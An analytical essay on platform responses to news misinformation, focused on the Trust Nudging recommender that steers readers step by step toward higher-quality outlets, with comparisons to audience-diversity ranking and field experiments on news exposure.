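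Reddit's "quarantine" is closer to demotion than a ban is. A quarantined community disappears from Reddit's front page and search results, and anyone who opens it sees a warning first. When Reddit quarantined The_Donald in June 2019, the community's moderators created a backup site and advertised it to members. But most members stayed on Reddit for another eight months, and moved in large numbers only after Reddit took away most users' ability to post in February 2020. This is a single case, but it suggests that people will put up with reduced visibility for much longer than with being unable to post.

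### Which measures people accept

Users who stay on a platform may still resent what it does. King, Phillips and Carley (2025), in *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*, surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten possible measures. Labels on false posts, notices to the people who posted them and fact-checks of advertising were relatively popular. Participants were less keen on de-emphasizing posts, removing them or banning repeat offenders, although many thought bans would work fairly well.

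Two results in this ranking don't fit the idea that people simply prefer gentle measures. The least popular measure by a large margin was a temporary delay for users trying to post something they had barely looked at. This delay is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Investment in local news media, probably the closest of the ten measures to offering people better news, also did badly because participants doubted that it would help.

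Perceived fairness predicted support about twice as strongly as perceived effectiveness and about nine times as strongly as intrusiveness (the coefficients were 0.62, 0.30 and 0.07). These are correlations, and people may call a measure fair because they already like it. Still, they weaken the argument that readers will accept alternatives to demotion because the alternatives are less intrusive. Readers might dislike a recommendation that looks politically biased as much as a demotion.

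Democrats supported the measures more than Republicans and independents did, and Republicans gave fairness even more weight than Democrats did. Participants also preferred that platforms adopt the measures voluntarily rather than under government orders.

People become more willing to remove content when the harm is serious. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* presented 2,564 respondents with posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination, and varied the circumstances. Despite clear differences between political camps, most respondents put stopping harmful misinformation ahead of protecting free speech. They were more likely to remove a post or suspend an account if the consequences were severe or the user had done it before. This is consistent with the survey by King and colleagues, which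 asked people to rate removal alongside milder options such as labels, because someone may prefer a label and still accept removal in a serious case.

King and colleagues asked about posts already verified as misinformation, but in practice users often disagree about whether a post is misinformation. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) instead asked people about particular items, covering misinformation and harm before asking what a platform should do. Respondents could say that they did not have enough information to judge. People are unlikely to want a platform to demote a post they think is true, so support for demotion in principle probably overstates support for decisions to demote actual posts.

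### Why a neutral rule can look biased

In a 2022 Pew Research poll that King and colleagues cite, about 70 percent of Republicans thought major technology companies favored liberal views over conservative ones. Only 22 percent of Democrats thought the companies favored conservatives.

Mohsen Mosleh and others studied 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts during the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times more likely to end up suspended than those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020 (The Hill, *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*). But the Trump accounts had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The difference in sharing remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality of the sites, and even when only Republicans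 did.

A rule that ignores politics can produce such a gap. Suppose each side has 1,000 accounts, and each account posts 10 links. Suppose also that 2 percent of side A's links are false, compared with 8 percent of side B's.

| | Side A | Side B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links posted | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| False links, which the platform demotes | 200 | 800 | 4 |
| Accounts with two or more false links, if these occur at random | about 16 | about 188 | about 12 |

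A rule that demotes every false link affects side B four times as often as side A. A rule that penalizes accounts after two false links affects side B nearly twelve times as often, because few accounts on side A reach the limit. In reality, a small number of accounts share many of the false stories, so the second ratio could be quite different. Under either rule, though, users on side B would see far more of their friends penalized and might well conclude that the platform was against them.

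The same imbalance appears when users do the judging. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes on X, where a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform.

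These studies show that unequal penalties alone are poor evidence of bias, though they don't prove that platforms apply their rules evenly. MIT Sloan reports that David Rand, one of the researchers, and other scholars shared their findings with the US Federal Trade Commission when it opened an inquiry into how platforms restrict users because of what they say. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry Into Tech Censorship* adds that recommendation algorithms may favor the right even while moderation affects it more. It cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which new users' feeds leaned heavily toward content that favored the AfD, a far-right German party.

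Offering alternatives would not remove the imbalance. In the example, a system that placed a better article next to every false link would interrupt side B four times as often as side A. It would not penalize anyone, but readers on side B could still find it patronizing.

### When nobody notices the demotion

Readers can resent a demotion only if they learn of it. Labels and bans are easy to notice, and a quarantine comes with a warning screen, but ordinary demotion is not visible in a reader's feed. Filtering may also go unnoticed if it removes only a few posts. Neither the demotion in the DuckDuckGo experiment nor the filtering in the 2020 election experiment produced a measurable backlash, but the researchers did not ask people how they would feel about the intervention if they knew of it.

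Publishers and group administrators are more likely to find out, because the platform tells them or their traffic falls. They can then tell their followers, as some Facebook group administrators did.

A platform can therefore avoid some resistance by demoting content quietly. But King and colleagues conclude from their survey that people want transparency and a say in what they see, and they recommend giving users a way to challenge decisions. Hidden demotion offers none of this. If users discover it, those who already suspect the platform of bias have a new reason to distrust it, including when it recommends better news.

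## How can a recommender pick a better source that a reader will accept?

A recommendation only helps if the reader accepts it, so a recommender has to estimate which better sources that reader might trust. Trust Nudging bases this estimate on what the reader already reads. Among sources of higher quality than the reader's average, it recommends the one most similar to the reader's current sources.

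Horne and colleagues first describe the idea for articles. When someone is about to read or share an article, the system finds a better one that the person is also likely to trust and shows the two together. The version they simulated works with whole sources instead. It needs three inputs:

- a map of the relationships between news outlets, which serves to estimate how likely a reader is to trust an unfamiliar one
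- a quality score from 0 to 1 and a political leaning from −1 (left) to 1 (right) for every outlet
- a list of the sources that the reader now reads or trusts, such as the news pages someone follows on Facebook

An outlet's leaning is an average of ratings by BuzzFeed, Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides, a website that places outlets on a left-right scale. Horne and colleagues gave each of the few unrated outlets the average quality and leaning of its neighbors on the map.

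### A map of who copies whom

News outlets often republish each other's articles word for word. Horne and colleagues assume that outlets that copy a lot from each other have similar values, topics and styles, and that a reader who trusts one of them is more likely to trust another than a better source chosen at random. An earlier study, *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (Horne and Adalı, 2018), gives this assumption some support. It covered 92 sources and found that they were much more likely to republish material from outlets with a similar audience, so mainstream outlets tended to copy from other mainstream outlets and hyperpartisan outlets from other hyperpartisan ones.

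The map for Trust Nudging combines *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a public dataset of news articles from 2018, with articles that the researchers collected in the first nine months of 2019. Together these make 1,814,682 articles from 271 sources. The method has four steps:

1. Turn each article into a list of numbers, one for each word. The number is high if the word is frequent in that article and rare in the others.
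2. Compare articles from different sources by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two articles use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. A pair that scores at least 0.85 counts as a near-verbatim copy.
3. Use the time of publication to work out which outlet copied the other.
4. Draw an arrow from the original outlet to the one that copied it. The more articles it copied, relative to how many the source published, the stronger the link.

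This produced 102,879 pairs of articles and a network of 195 sources. The other 76 sources dropped out because they had never copied an article or had one copied. The model therefore can't recommend an outlet that writes all its own articles and that nobody republishes, however good it is.

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, had already used the method on the 2018 articles alone. Software that looks for tightly linked groups found five communities: US mainstream media, UK mainstream media, left-wing blogs, a group of right-wing and conspiracy sites, and a group that mixed Russian state media with conspiracy sites. By the paper's counts, about 78 percent of copied pairs stayed within one community. This figure is high partly because the software groups outlets so that most links fall inside a group. But the communities also differed in credibility, which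 the software had no information about. In the US mainstream group, 74 percent of the sources had a clearly good credibility rating, compared with 8 percent in the Russian and conspiracy group, where most had no clear rating.

The map also puts some outlets in unexpected communities. The New York Times, The Atlantic and MSNBC ended up in the right-wing and conspiracy community because outlets such as the Drudge Report and Hot Air had often copied from them, mostly about Donald Trump's speeches and data privacy. Trump Times, a right-wing blog, landed in the US mainstream community because it copied only from Fox News. These outlets were on the edges of their communities, but they show that two outlets can be close on the map without being trusted by the same readers. A regular reader of Hot Air may well distrust The New York Times, even if Hot Air reprints its transcripts.

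Outlets may even copy a story and then attack it. In November 2018 The Guardian reported a secret meeting between Trump's former campaign manager, Paul Manafort, and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. The Russophile, an alternative news aggregator, copied the story verbatim, then copied another site's article calling the story fabricated. Both copies count as links on the map.

### How the map becomes a set of distances

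The model needs a distance between any two outlets, including those that have never copied from each other. Horne and colleagues calculate it with *node2vec*, a general method for networks that Grover and Leskovec (2016) adapted from language processing. It gives similar numbers to outlets with similar neighbors, just as the original method does for words that appear in similar contexts.

The software starts at one outlet, follows links at random for a while, and records which other outlets it passes. It repeats this many times from every starting point. It also gives each outlet a vector, which in Trust Nudging is a list of 64 numbers, and adjusts these numbers until they predict the recorded neighbors as well as possible. The predicted probability of finding outlet *n* in the neighborhood of outlet *u* is

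P(n | u) = exp(f(n) · f(u)) / Σ exp(f(v) · f(u))

where f(u) is the vector of outlet *u*, and the sum runs over all outlets *v* on the map. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. To make the probability high for real neighbors, the software has to give them vectors that point in a similar direction. Two outlets that share many neighbors thus end up close together even without a direct link.

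The settings for the random walks affect which sources end up close together. According to Grover and Leskovec, walks that stay near the starting point group nodes with similar roles, such as two hubs in different parts of the network, while walks that go farther group nodes from the same community. Trust Nudging needs sources grouped by community. Grouping them by role might put the Associated Press close to the Russian agency Tass, because both supply articles to many other outlets, although their readers have little in common. Horne and colleagues don't report the settings they used.

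A reader also has a position on the map, which is the average of the vectors of the reader's sources. The reader's quality and leaning are averages over the same list.

### The trust cost

For each source that the model could offer, it calculates a trust cost:

t = (1 − α) · |difference in leaning| / 2 + α · (1 − cosine similarity)

The difference in leaning is between the reader's average and the new source's. Leanings run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 2, and dividing by 2 puts the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The cosine similarity compares the reader's vector with the source's, as it did for articles, and is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the map counts relative to politics, with equal weight at 0.5.

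Among all sources with higher quality than the reader's average, the model recommends the one with the lowest t. It will choose a source that is only slightly better if that source is the most similar. The formula doesn't exclude sources the reader already follows, but the simulation presumably did, since otherwise the model would often recommend one of them.

Horne and colleagues call t the probability that a reader will trust a new source, given the reader's current ones. But t rises as the source becomes less familiar, so it behaves as a measure of distrust. The simulation sets the chance that a reader accepts a source at 1 − t, so a t of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. The researchers assumed this conversion and did not fit it to data on what readers accept. It can also fail at the extremes, because cosine similarity can be negative, which could push t above 1.

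The 1 − t rule applies while the reader has room for another source. Horne and colleagues assume that people can follow at most L sources. A reader who already follows L adds the new source, then drops one at random. Each source's chance of being dropped is its trust cost divided by the total trust cost of all the sources, including the new one. If the reader drops the new source, they have rejected the recommendation.

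Quality does not affect which source a reader drops. The source least like the rest of the list is the most likely to go, whether it is the worst or the best. This is a plausible description of people, who rarely give up a source because of its rating. It also means that the average quality of someone's reading can fall after a successful recommendation, if the dropped source is better than the new one.

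### A worked example

User A, one of four readers the researchers invented, reads Infowars, Newswars, Prison Planet, Veterans Today and Natural News. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones runs three of these. User A's sources average 0.075 for quality and 0.622 for leaning, which is well to the right.

The model first offers Freedom Bunker, a right-wing source with a quality of 0.3 and a leaning of 0.5. The leanings differ by 0.622 − 0.5 = 0.122, so the political term is 0.122 / 2 = 0.061. Horne and colleagues report that User A had a 96.7 percent chance of accepting the source. If this figure is 1 − t, the total trust cost was 0.033.

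The paper doesn't give the values of α and L, but its example sets a lower bound on α. The total cost is a weighted average of 0.061 and the distance on the map. Since the total is only 0.033, the map distance must be smaller than that, and α must be at least about 0.46. If α is 0.5, the distance is 0.005, which would put Freedom Bunker in almost exactly the same place as User A. This is plausible because *Different Spirals of Sameness* had earlier mapped Freedom Bunker in the densely linked core of the Russian and conspiracy community, together with Newswars and Prison Planet.

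Suppose User A accepts the new source, which has a quality of 0.3, and drops one with a quality of 0. The five original scores add up to 5 × 0.075 = 0.375, so the new average is (0.375 + 0.3 − 0) / 5 = 0.135. The model will then offer only sources above 0.135. But if one source had supplied all of the 0.375 and User A dropped it, the average would fall to 0.3 / 5 = 0.06.

The reported chance of acceptance fits the rule for a list with room better than the rule for a full list. But all four readers begin and end with five sources, which suggests that five is the limit and their lists were full from the start. If the five sources and the new one all had the same trust cost, the new one would lose the lottery one time in six, so its chance of acceptance would be about 83 percent. Freedom Bunker's chance would be higher if it was closer to User A's average than the others were. Still, the paper's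 percentages may describe how similar the first offers were more than how often the simulated readers kept them.

### Four simulated readers

The other three readers' first offers were also likely to be accepted, with reported chances of 97.8, 99.3 and 94.2 percent. All four readers eventually reached an average quality of 1, the highest possible. Each step in the table is one round of the simulation, in which the model makes one offer.

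| Reader | Starting sources | Final sources | Quality at start | Leaning, start to end | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Infowars, Newswars, Prison Planet, Veterans Today, Natural News | National Review, Real Clear Politics, The American Conservative, Politico, Fortune | 0.075 | 0.622 to 0.516 | 54 |
| User B | Daily Kos, Shareblue, Bipartisan Report, Delaware Liberal, Addicting Info | CBS News, The New York Times, The Guardian, Washington Post, The Denver Post | 0.350 | −0.854 to −0.500 | 14 |
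| User C | Breitbart, Conservative TreeHouse, CNS News, The Epoch Times, Western Journal | Real Clear Politics, National Review, Fortune, The American Conservative, Politico | 0.524 | 1.0 to 0.516 | 20 |
| User D | 21st Century Wire, Mint Press News, Global Research, The Duran, Intellihub | FiveThirtyEight, Business Insider, NPR, The Hill, BBC | 0.098 | −0.158 to −0.250 | 59 |

These are simulated readers, and their acceptance is an assumption of the model. No person received any of these recommendations.

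The two readers who began with the worst sources took by far the longest. Users A and C ended up with the same five outlets, though one started with conspiracy sites and the other with Breitbart. Three of the four readers became less partisan, although the model isn't designed to reduce partisanship. This is probably because the top-scoring sources are less extreme than the ones these readers started with. User D started near the center and moved slightly to the left.

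Every reader's average reached 1, but the model's rules nearly guarantee this result. As long as a reader's average is below 1, the model can offer a better source, and the reader has some chance of accepting it, so repeated offers eventually remove the poor sources. A refusal has no consequences, since the reader neither leaves the platform nor becomes more suspicious, and the model makes another offer in the next round. The path to 1 and the number of steps are therefore more informative than the final average, though they also depend on the assumed chances of acceptance.

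Those chances are generous. If real readers accepted one recommendation in fifty instead of nearly every one, User A's 54 steps would become more than 2,500, which would take about seven years at one recommendation a day. Horne and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that real readers may reach a point where they can no longer be nudged and the quality of their reading levels off below the top. They call for studies with users.

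Trust Nudging can also recommend poor sources on the way to better ones. Freedom Bunker scores only 0.3, and User D's first recommendation scored 0.2. For one reader, moving from the alternative site TheAntiMedia to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, is easier than moving to NPR, the American public radio network. If RT scores higher than TheAntiMedia, the model may recommend it as a step toward NPR. The search engine DuckDuckGo demoted Russian state-affiliated outlets in the experiment described earlier, while Trust Nudging could bring RT new readers, some of whom might never move on to a better source.

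Whether a platform should recommend a source that is only somewhat better depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. A person who moves from a site with a score of 0 to one with 0.3 gains something, but the platform also endorses the second site by recommending it. Horne and colleagues add that readers continue to see false stories without any warning until they have moved on, and may form beliefs that are hard to change later. A malicious publisher could also aim for a middling score to get recommended.

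The quality scores along the route are also open to dispute. A reader can average 1 only if every source on the list scores 1, so The American Conservative must have had a perfect score in the simulation. But *Different Spirals of Sameness*, which shares two authors with the Trust Nudging paper and appeared in the same year, lists The American Conservative among right-wing conspiracy sites.

Horne and colleagues suggest that the map could compare outlets by writing style, by their position on particular topics, or by a combination of such relationships. They also suggest that the trust cost could take into account whether a friend has read or shared an article. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021), from the same group, develops the map to judge unrated sources by their copying, for instance by checking whether an unknown outlet sits between two known ones or copies from both reliable and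 unreliable sources. A recommender could use such estimates for new websites, but an outlet's quality score would then partly depend on its place on the map, and the model requires quality and closeness to be separate.

### Ranking by the diversity of the audience

Trust Nudging relies on expert ratings for quality and on copied articles for trust, while another method uses information from readers for both. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, observe that websites read only by committed supporters of one party tend to have low journalistic standards. They therefore rank websites higher when their visitors differ politically. Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia, one of the researchers, explains in the University of South Florida's *Researchers find new way to amplify trustworthy news content on social media* (2022) that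 low-quality content often goes viral among like-minded people because it matches what they already believe. An algorithm that uses engagement as a measure of quality then promotes the content further.

Bhadani and colleagues used the web browsing records of 6,890 Americans, collected with their consent in seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. The participants had also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (1) to strong Republican (7). The researchers combined these data with NewsGuard's scores for 3,765 websites.

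A website's popularity was almost useless as a sign of its reliability. The correlation between number of visitors and NewsGuard score was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The political diversity of a website's visitors was a better sign, with a correlation of 0.38 after adjusting for the audience's average politics. Diversity here is the variance of the visitors' positions on the political scale, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

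The relationship is moderate overall and stronger among websites with mostly Republican audiences. For these websites, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a NewsGuard score 13.1 points higher, compared with 2.8 points for websites with mostly Democratic audiences. The link for the Democratic group was no longer statistically significant when frequent visitors counted for more than occasional ones. Diversity is thus mainly useful for telling reliable from unreliable websites on the right.

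The researchers added this signal to collaborative filtering, a standard technique that recommends what similar people like. It finds the ten users whose browsing is most like the reader's and who have also visited a given website, and predicts the reader's interest from theirs. Interest here means the share of a person's page views that a website receives, with extra weight for websites that few others visit. The new version adds a bonus between 0 and 1:

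bonus = 1 / (1 + exp(−(variance − 4.25)))

The value 4.25 is the average variance of all websites in the data, so an average website gets a bonus of 0.5. Four imaginary audiences show how the formula behaves:

| Audience | Variance | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Only strong Republicans | 0 | 0.01 |
| Half strong Democrats, half independents | 2.25 | 0.12 |
| Equal numbers at all seven points | 4 | 0.44 |
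| Half strong Democrats, half strong Republicans | 9 | 0.99 |

A website that only independents read would also have a variance of 0 and get almost no bonus, even though its audience is as moderate as possible. The highest bonus goes to a website read only by people at the two extremes.

The bonus can easily outweigh a reader's interest. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a website with 1 percent of a reader's page views and 0.01 percent of everyone's has an interest score of about 0.09. The difference in bonus between the second and third audiences in the table is more than three times as large. So diversity may decide most of the order among websites that a reader visits only occasionally.

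### What the ranking achieved on past data

Bhadani and colleagues hid 30 percent of the websites each participant had visited and used the other 70 percent to find similar users. Then they ranked the hidden news websites and checked the NewsGuard scores of those at the top. Plain collaborative filtering put less reliable websites at the top than a ranking by the participant's own number of visits. With the diversity bonus, the top websites were more reliable than those chosen by plain collaborative filtering, the participant's own visits, or overall popularity.

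The improvement came with little loss of accuracy. Precision, the share of recommended websites that are also among the person's most visited, was slightly lower with the bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for the shortest lists. Those lists matter most if a platform wants to show one better source next to an article. When the researchers shuffled the bonuses at random among the websites, most of the resulting rankings predicted visits less well than the ranking with the real bonuses, so the bonus does more than reorder the list at random.

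The bonus raised reliability most for readers whose usual websites were the least trustworthy. It also helped Republicans, people who mainly visited conservative websites, those with the most one-sided reading in either direction, and the heaviest news readers. Plain collaborative filtering had lowered reliability the most for conservative and one-sided readers, because it recommended what similar people were reading. To compare groups, the researchers gave more weight to the top of the list, counting the highest-ranked website twice as much as the second.

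This is an encouraging contrast with Trust Nudging, where the readers with the worst sources had to take the most steps. But the test was easier in one respect, because the algorithm ranked only websites that a person had already visited, and so had accepted at least once. For a person who visits both a conspiracy site and a local newspaper, it could put the newspaper on top. The test did not measure what would happen if the algorithm offered the newspaper to someone who had never opened it, which is the case Trust Nudging was designed for.

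Bhadani and colleagues also had no data on whether people would engage with the reordered recommendations or like them. They did check for political bias by counting how often the bonus pushed trustworthy websites out of the top of the list, and they found no consistent difference between left-leaning and right-leaning ones. That may matter to readers who suspect platforms of bias.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a similar pattern in an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. However, the study was about ranking comments, and it measured quality by signs such as respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Polite comments can be inaccurate, so the study supports the general idea that audience diversity indicates quality, but is weaker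 evidence that it works for news. Ciampaglia has since asked whether diversity of age or gender would also be a useful signal, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *Breaking the Loop*.

A platform could combine the two methods. If experts have not rated a website, the platform can use audience diversity in place of a quality score, provided it knows or can infer its users' politics. Browsing records may be better than copied articles for estimating how readily readers will trust a new source. If many Infowars readers also visit a certain better website, other Infowars readers might accept it too, even if the two outlets have never copied from each other. Horne and colleagues designed their model to work with any map that reflects trust, and they recommend testing which kind reflects it best.

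### No test on real readers

Nobody appears to have published a test of Trust Nudging on real readers since 2019. Such a test would have to offer people sources at different trust costs, record which ones they accept, and check whether acceptance falls as t rises. Until then, the formula is a reasonable guess about how trust works.

The closest field experiment gives little reason to expect acceptance rates above 90 percent. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), Kurek, Budak and colleagues showed ads to 28,582 X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The ads asked them to follow an accurate source, either a health institution or a health influencer, and used either a neutral message or one that appealed to independence. Few people clicked, and the researchers concluded that such ads are not a cost-effective way to improve what people see.

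The most successful version combined the appeal to independence with a well-known institution, though one might expect people who follow misinformation to prefer an influencer, who is less official. This result doesn't contradict Trust Nudging, because Kurek and colleagues did not choose accounts that were close to what each user already followed. An advertisement is also easier to ignore than an article shown next to the one someone is about to share.

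Another experiment casts doubt on Trust Nudging's assumption that readers trust the sources on their lists. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) studied more than 3,000 American Facebook users for five weeks and found that people are rather passive in choosing which news outlets to follow. Some of the sources on a reader's list may therefore be there by accident or habit. Where that is so, a recommender that stays close to the list may be more cautious than necessary.

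## When does a small step work better than recommending the best source at once?

Horne and colleagues contrast the small steps of Trust Nudging with what they call gold-standard recommendation, which offers every reader a top-rated source whatever they read now. Their case for the small step rests on four premises:

1. Readers accept sources they trust, often without checking much of what those sources publish.
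2. Trust falls as a source gets further from what the reader reads now.
3. Each source a reader accepts brings better sources closer.
4. Refused recommendations cost the recommender its credit, until the reader ignores it or leaves.

Without the loss of credit, a platform could simply keep offering the best source until the reader took it.

Horne and colleagues also argue that Trust Nudging gives mediocre publishers a financial reason to improve. If a platform recommends only the best outlets, a mediocre one gains nothing by improving a little. Under Trust Nudging, it could gain readers from the outlets just below it.

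### Latitude of acceptance and bounded confidence

The idea that people move only a short way at a time appears in social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. In this theory, a person has a range of positions they accept on an issue (the latitude of acceptance), a range they reject (the latitude of rejection), and a range in between that they have no strong feelings about. A message close to the person's own view seems even closer than it is, and the person tends to move toward it. A message deep in the latitude of rejection seems more extreme than it is and may push the person the other way. People who care a lot about an issue reject more positions, which leaves less room to move them.

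This supports small steps for committed readers, though not the smallest possible ones. A message that nearly matches a reader's view can change it only a little, and the most useful message is further from it but still tolerable. Trust Nudging instead picks the closest source that is better than the reader's average.

Bounded-confidence models, which Guillaume Deffuant and others developed around 2000, formalize a similar idea. Each person's opinion is a number, and people respond only to opinions within a fixed distance of their own. Suppose a reader at 0.1 ignores anything more than 0.2 away and otherwise moves halfway toward what they read. A source at 0.9 has no effect, however often the reader sees it. But two exposures to a source at 0.25 move the reader to about 0.21, which brings a source at 0.4 within range.

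With a cutoff like this one, the gold-standard recommendation never works on a distant reader. In Trust Nudging, which has no cutoff, the chance of acceptance falls steadily as the trust cost rises, so a reader will eventually accept even a distant source if it is offered repeatedly.

### Both versions took about as long

Horne and colleagues compared the two approaches on User A, the invented Infowars reader. They removed the trust cost from the choice of source, so the model picked a source only because it would raise the reader's average quality. The trust cost started much higher than under Trust Nudging, then fell because the good sources on User A's list moved User A's position on the map toward other good sources.

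Yet both versions brought User A to an average quality of 1 at about the same time, so small steps had no real advantage in speed in the simulation. This is probably because User A refused distant sources more often but gained more from each one accepted. The rule for a full reading list also favors distant sources. If a new source has ten times the trust cost of each of the reader's five present ones, the lottery removes it 10 times in 15, so it stays on the list one time in three. That rate seems too high for an Infowars reader offered The New York Times.

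Horne and colleagues acknowledge that real readers might distrust the system or leave the platform after repeated, abrupt recommendations. Their simulated readers could do neither, so the advantage they claim for small steps depends on behavior the simulation did not include.

### What quitting would change

Some invented numbers illustrate how much it could matter. Suppose that each refusal makes a reader quit for good with probability 0.2, and that otherwise the recommender tries again. If the reader accepts any one offer with probability p, the chance of acceptance before quitting is

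p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

A recommendation of the best source that readers accept 10 percent of the time eventually succeeds with probability 0.1 / 0.28, or 0.36. A small step that they accept 90 percent of the time eventually succeeds with probability 0.9 / 0.92, or 0.978, and five such steps in a row all succeed with probability 0.90.

Recommending the gold-standard source at once works better than small steps if readers accept that offer more than about 63 percent of the time. Even if they accept it only 10 percent of the time, five small steps do worse unless readers accept each one at least 47 percent of the time, since they have to take all five. The gap is much smaller if only one refusal in fifty makes a reader quit, with the gold-standard offer succeeding 85 percent of the time and the small steps 99 percent.

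These figures count only readers who reach the best source, so they omit the benefit to someone who takes three small steps and then quits. A reader who is offered the best source at once, turns it down and leaves gets no benefit.

The size of the step matters too. Suppose the best source is at a distance of 0.9, readers accept an offer at distance d with probability 1 − d, and each acceptance moves them all the way to the new source. The recommender can cover the distance in one jump or divide it into equal steps:

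| Number of steps | Acceptance of each offer | Chance of reaching the top if a fifth of refusals end in quitting | Average number of offers needed if nobody quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% | 10 |
| 2 | 55% | 74% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 82% | 81% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 11 |

Most of the benefit comes from splitting the distance into two steps. Ten steps are barely more reliable than five, and they need three times as many offers as two steps do, while the reader stays with poor sources in the meantime. Trust Nudging always chooses the closest better source, so it resembles the bottom row. On these assumptions, it would do better to take larger steps.

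### Many readers accept a distant source

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, measured how often people accept offers to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. Levy recruited American Facebook users through ads in early 2018, and 37,494 completed the first survey. Near the end, Levy offered one random group up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times, and another up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, while a control group received no offer. Nobody already followed the outlets they were offered, and subscribing took one click. Levy told people that the outlets could show them new perspectives but did not pay them to subscribe.

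When the outlets matched their own politics, 59 percent of participants subscribed to at least one, compared with 48 percent when the outlets came from the other side. Participants also preferred outlets they knew, and outlets that seemed moderate and close to their own views. Trust appears to fall with political distance, but subscriptions dropped by only 11 percentage points, and there is no sign of a cutoff for the average participant.

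With these two rates in the formula above, a single distant offer succeeds 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for two nearby offers in a row and 52 percent for five. The comparison is rough because Levy's rates are for taking at least one of four outlets. The distance in Levy's study was also political, and an outlet from the other side is not necessarily a better one.

Participants used their subscriptions. Among those who let Levy track their browsing, visits to the websites of the opposing outlets rose by 79 percent over two weeks, from 1.70 to 3.04. The effect on the political slant of the sites they visited weakened over time but lasted at least twelve weeks. Facebook probably limited this effect by showing people about half as many extra posts from opposing outlets as from like-minded ones (31 against 64). People were as likely to click on a post from one of their new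 outlets as on one from any other news outlet at the same place in the feed. Their political opinions did not measurably change.

Averages can hide large differences between readers. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) gave half of 102 users sliders for the topics and political stance of their recommended articles, while the other half could only vote articles up or down. Users with sliders were more likely than the others to steer toward less extreme articles if they had started with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to steer toward the extremes if they had started with milder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot". A news recommender could use similar sliders to let readers set the size of the step, although some would use them to move away from better news.

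### Does one accepted source bring the next one closer?

In Trust Nudging, adding a source to a reader's list automatically moves the reader toward similar sources. Two experiments that paid people to try a distant outlet give reasons to doubt this.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, as they explain in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They asked people in these households whether they would watch CNN for money, and randomized only those who were willing. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 people were paid $15 an hour to watch CNN and 459 were not paid.

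The paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). They had to pass quizzes on the programs to collect the money, and got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. They stayed conservative, but they became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. Their rating of Donald Trump on a scale of warmth fell by 3 points. These viewers learned from CNN despite their low opinion of it, so people can evidently accept information from a source they distrust once they have spent some time with it.

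The paid viewers lost some faith in Fox News, but their attitude to CNN did not change. Their disagreement with the statement that Fox News would discuss something bad Trump had done rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Lempinen reports that two months after the payments ended, they had gone back almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions.

In Beijing, a period of encouragement had a more lasting effect. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students 18 months of free access to software for getting around China's internet censorship. Only 55 percent of the students who received only free access, without further encouragement, activated the software, and they spent almost no time on foreign news websites.

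Chen and Yang also encouraged some students for four months. For the first two months they sent newsletters about foreign outlets, which had little effect. For the next two they offered $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four quizzes, with answers available on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Students who had activated the software then spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

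The reading continued after the payments stopped. The encouraged group, including students who never activated the software, spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students who had received only the software. The encouraged students also trusted foreign outlets more than before, and 23 percent paid to keep their access when the free subscription ended, although some may have wanted it for Google or social media. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. Readers cannot discover such a mistake without trying the source, so a recommender that offers only familiar-looking sources would not reveal it.

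Only the students stayed with the new source, perhaps because they came to value it, unlike the Fox News viewers. The students also had much less to keep up, a few minutes a week compared with nearly six hours for the Fox News viewers. An occasional article may therefore be easier to accept than a large change of habit, even when the sources are equally distant.

But the students' time on leading foreign news sites other than The New York Times stayed close to zero, although they did read more Wikipedia. Chen and Yang suggest that a second such site adds little once someone reads the first. This is discouraging for Trust Nudging, which has to replace a reader's whole list one source at a time.

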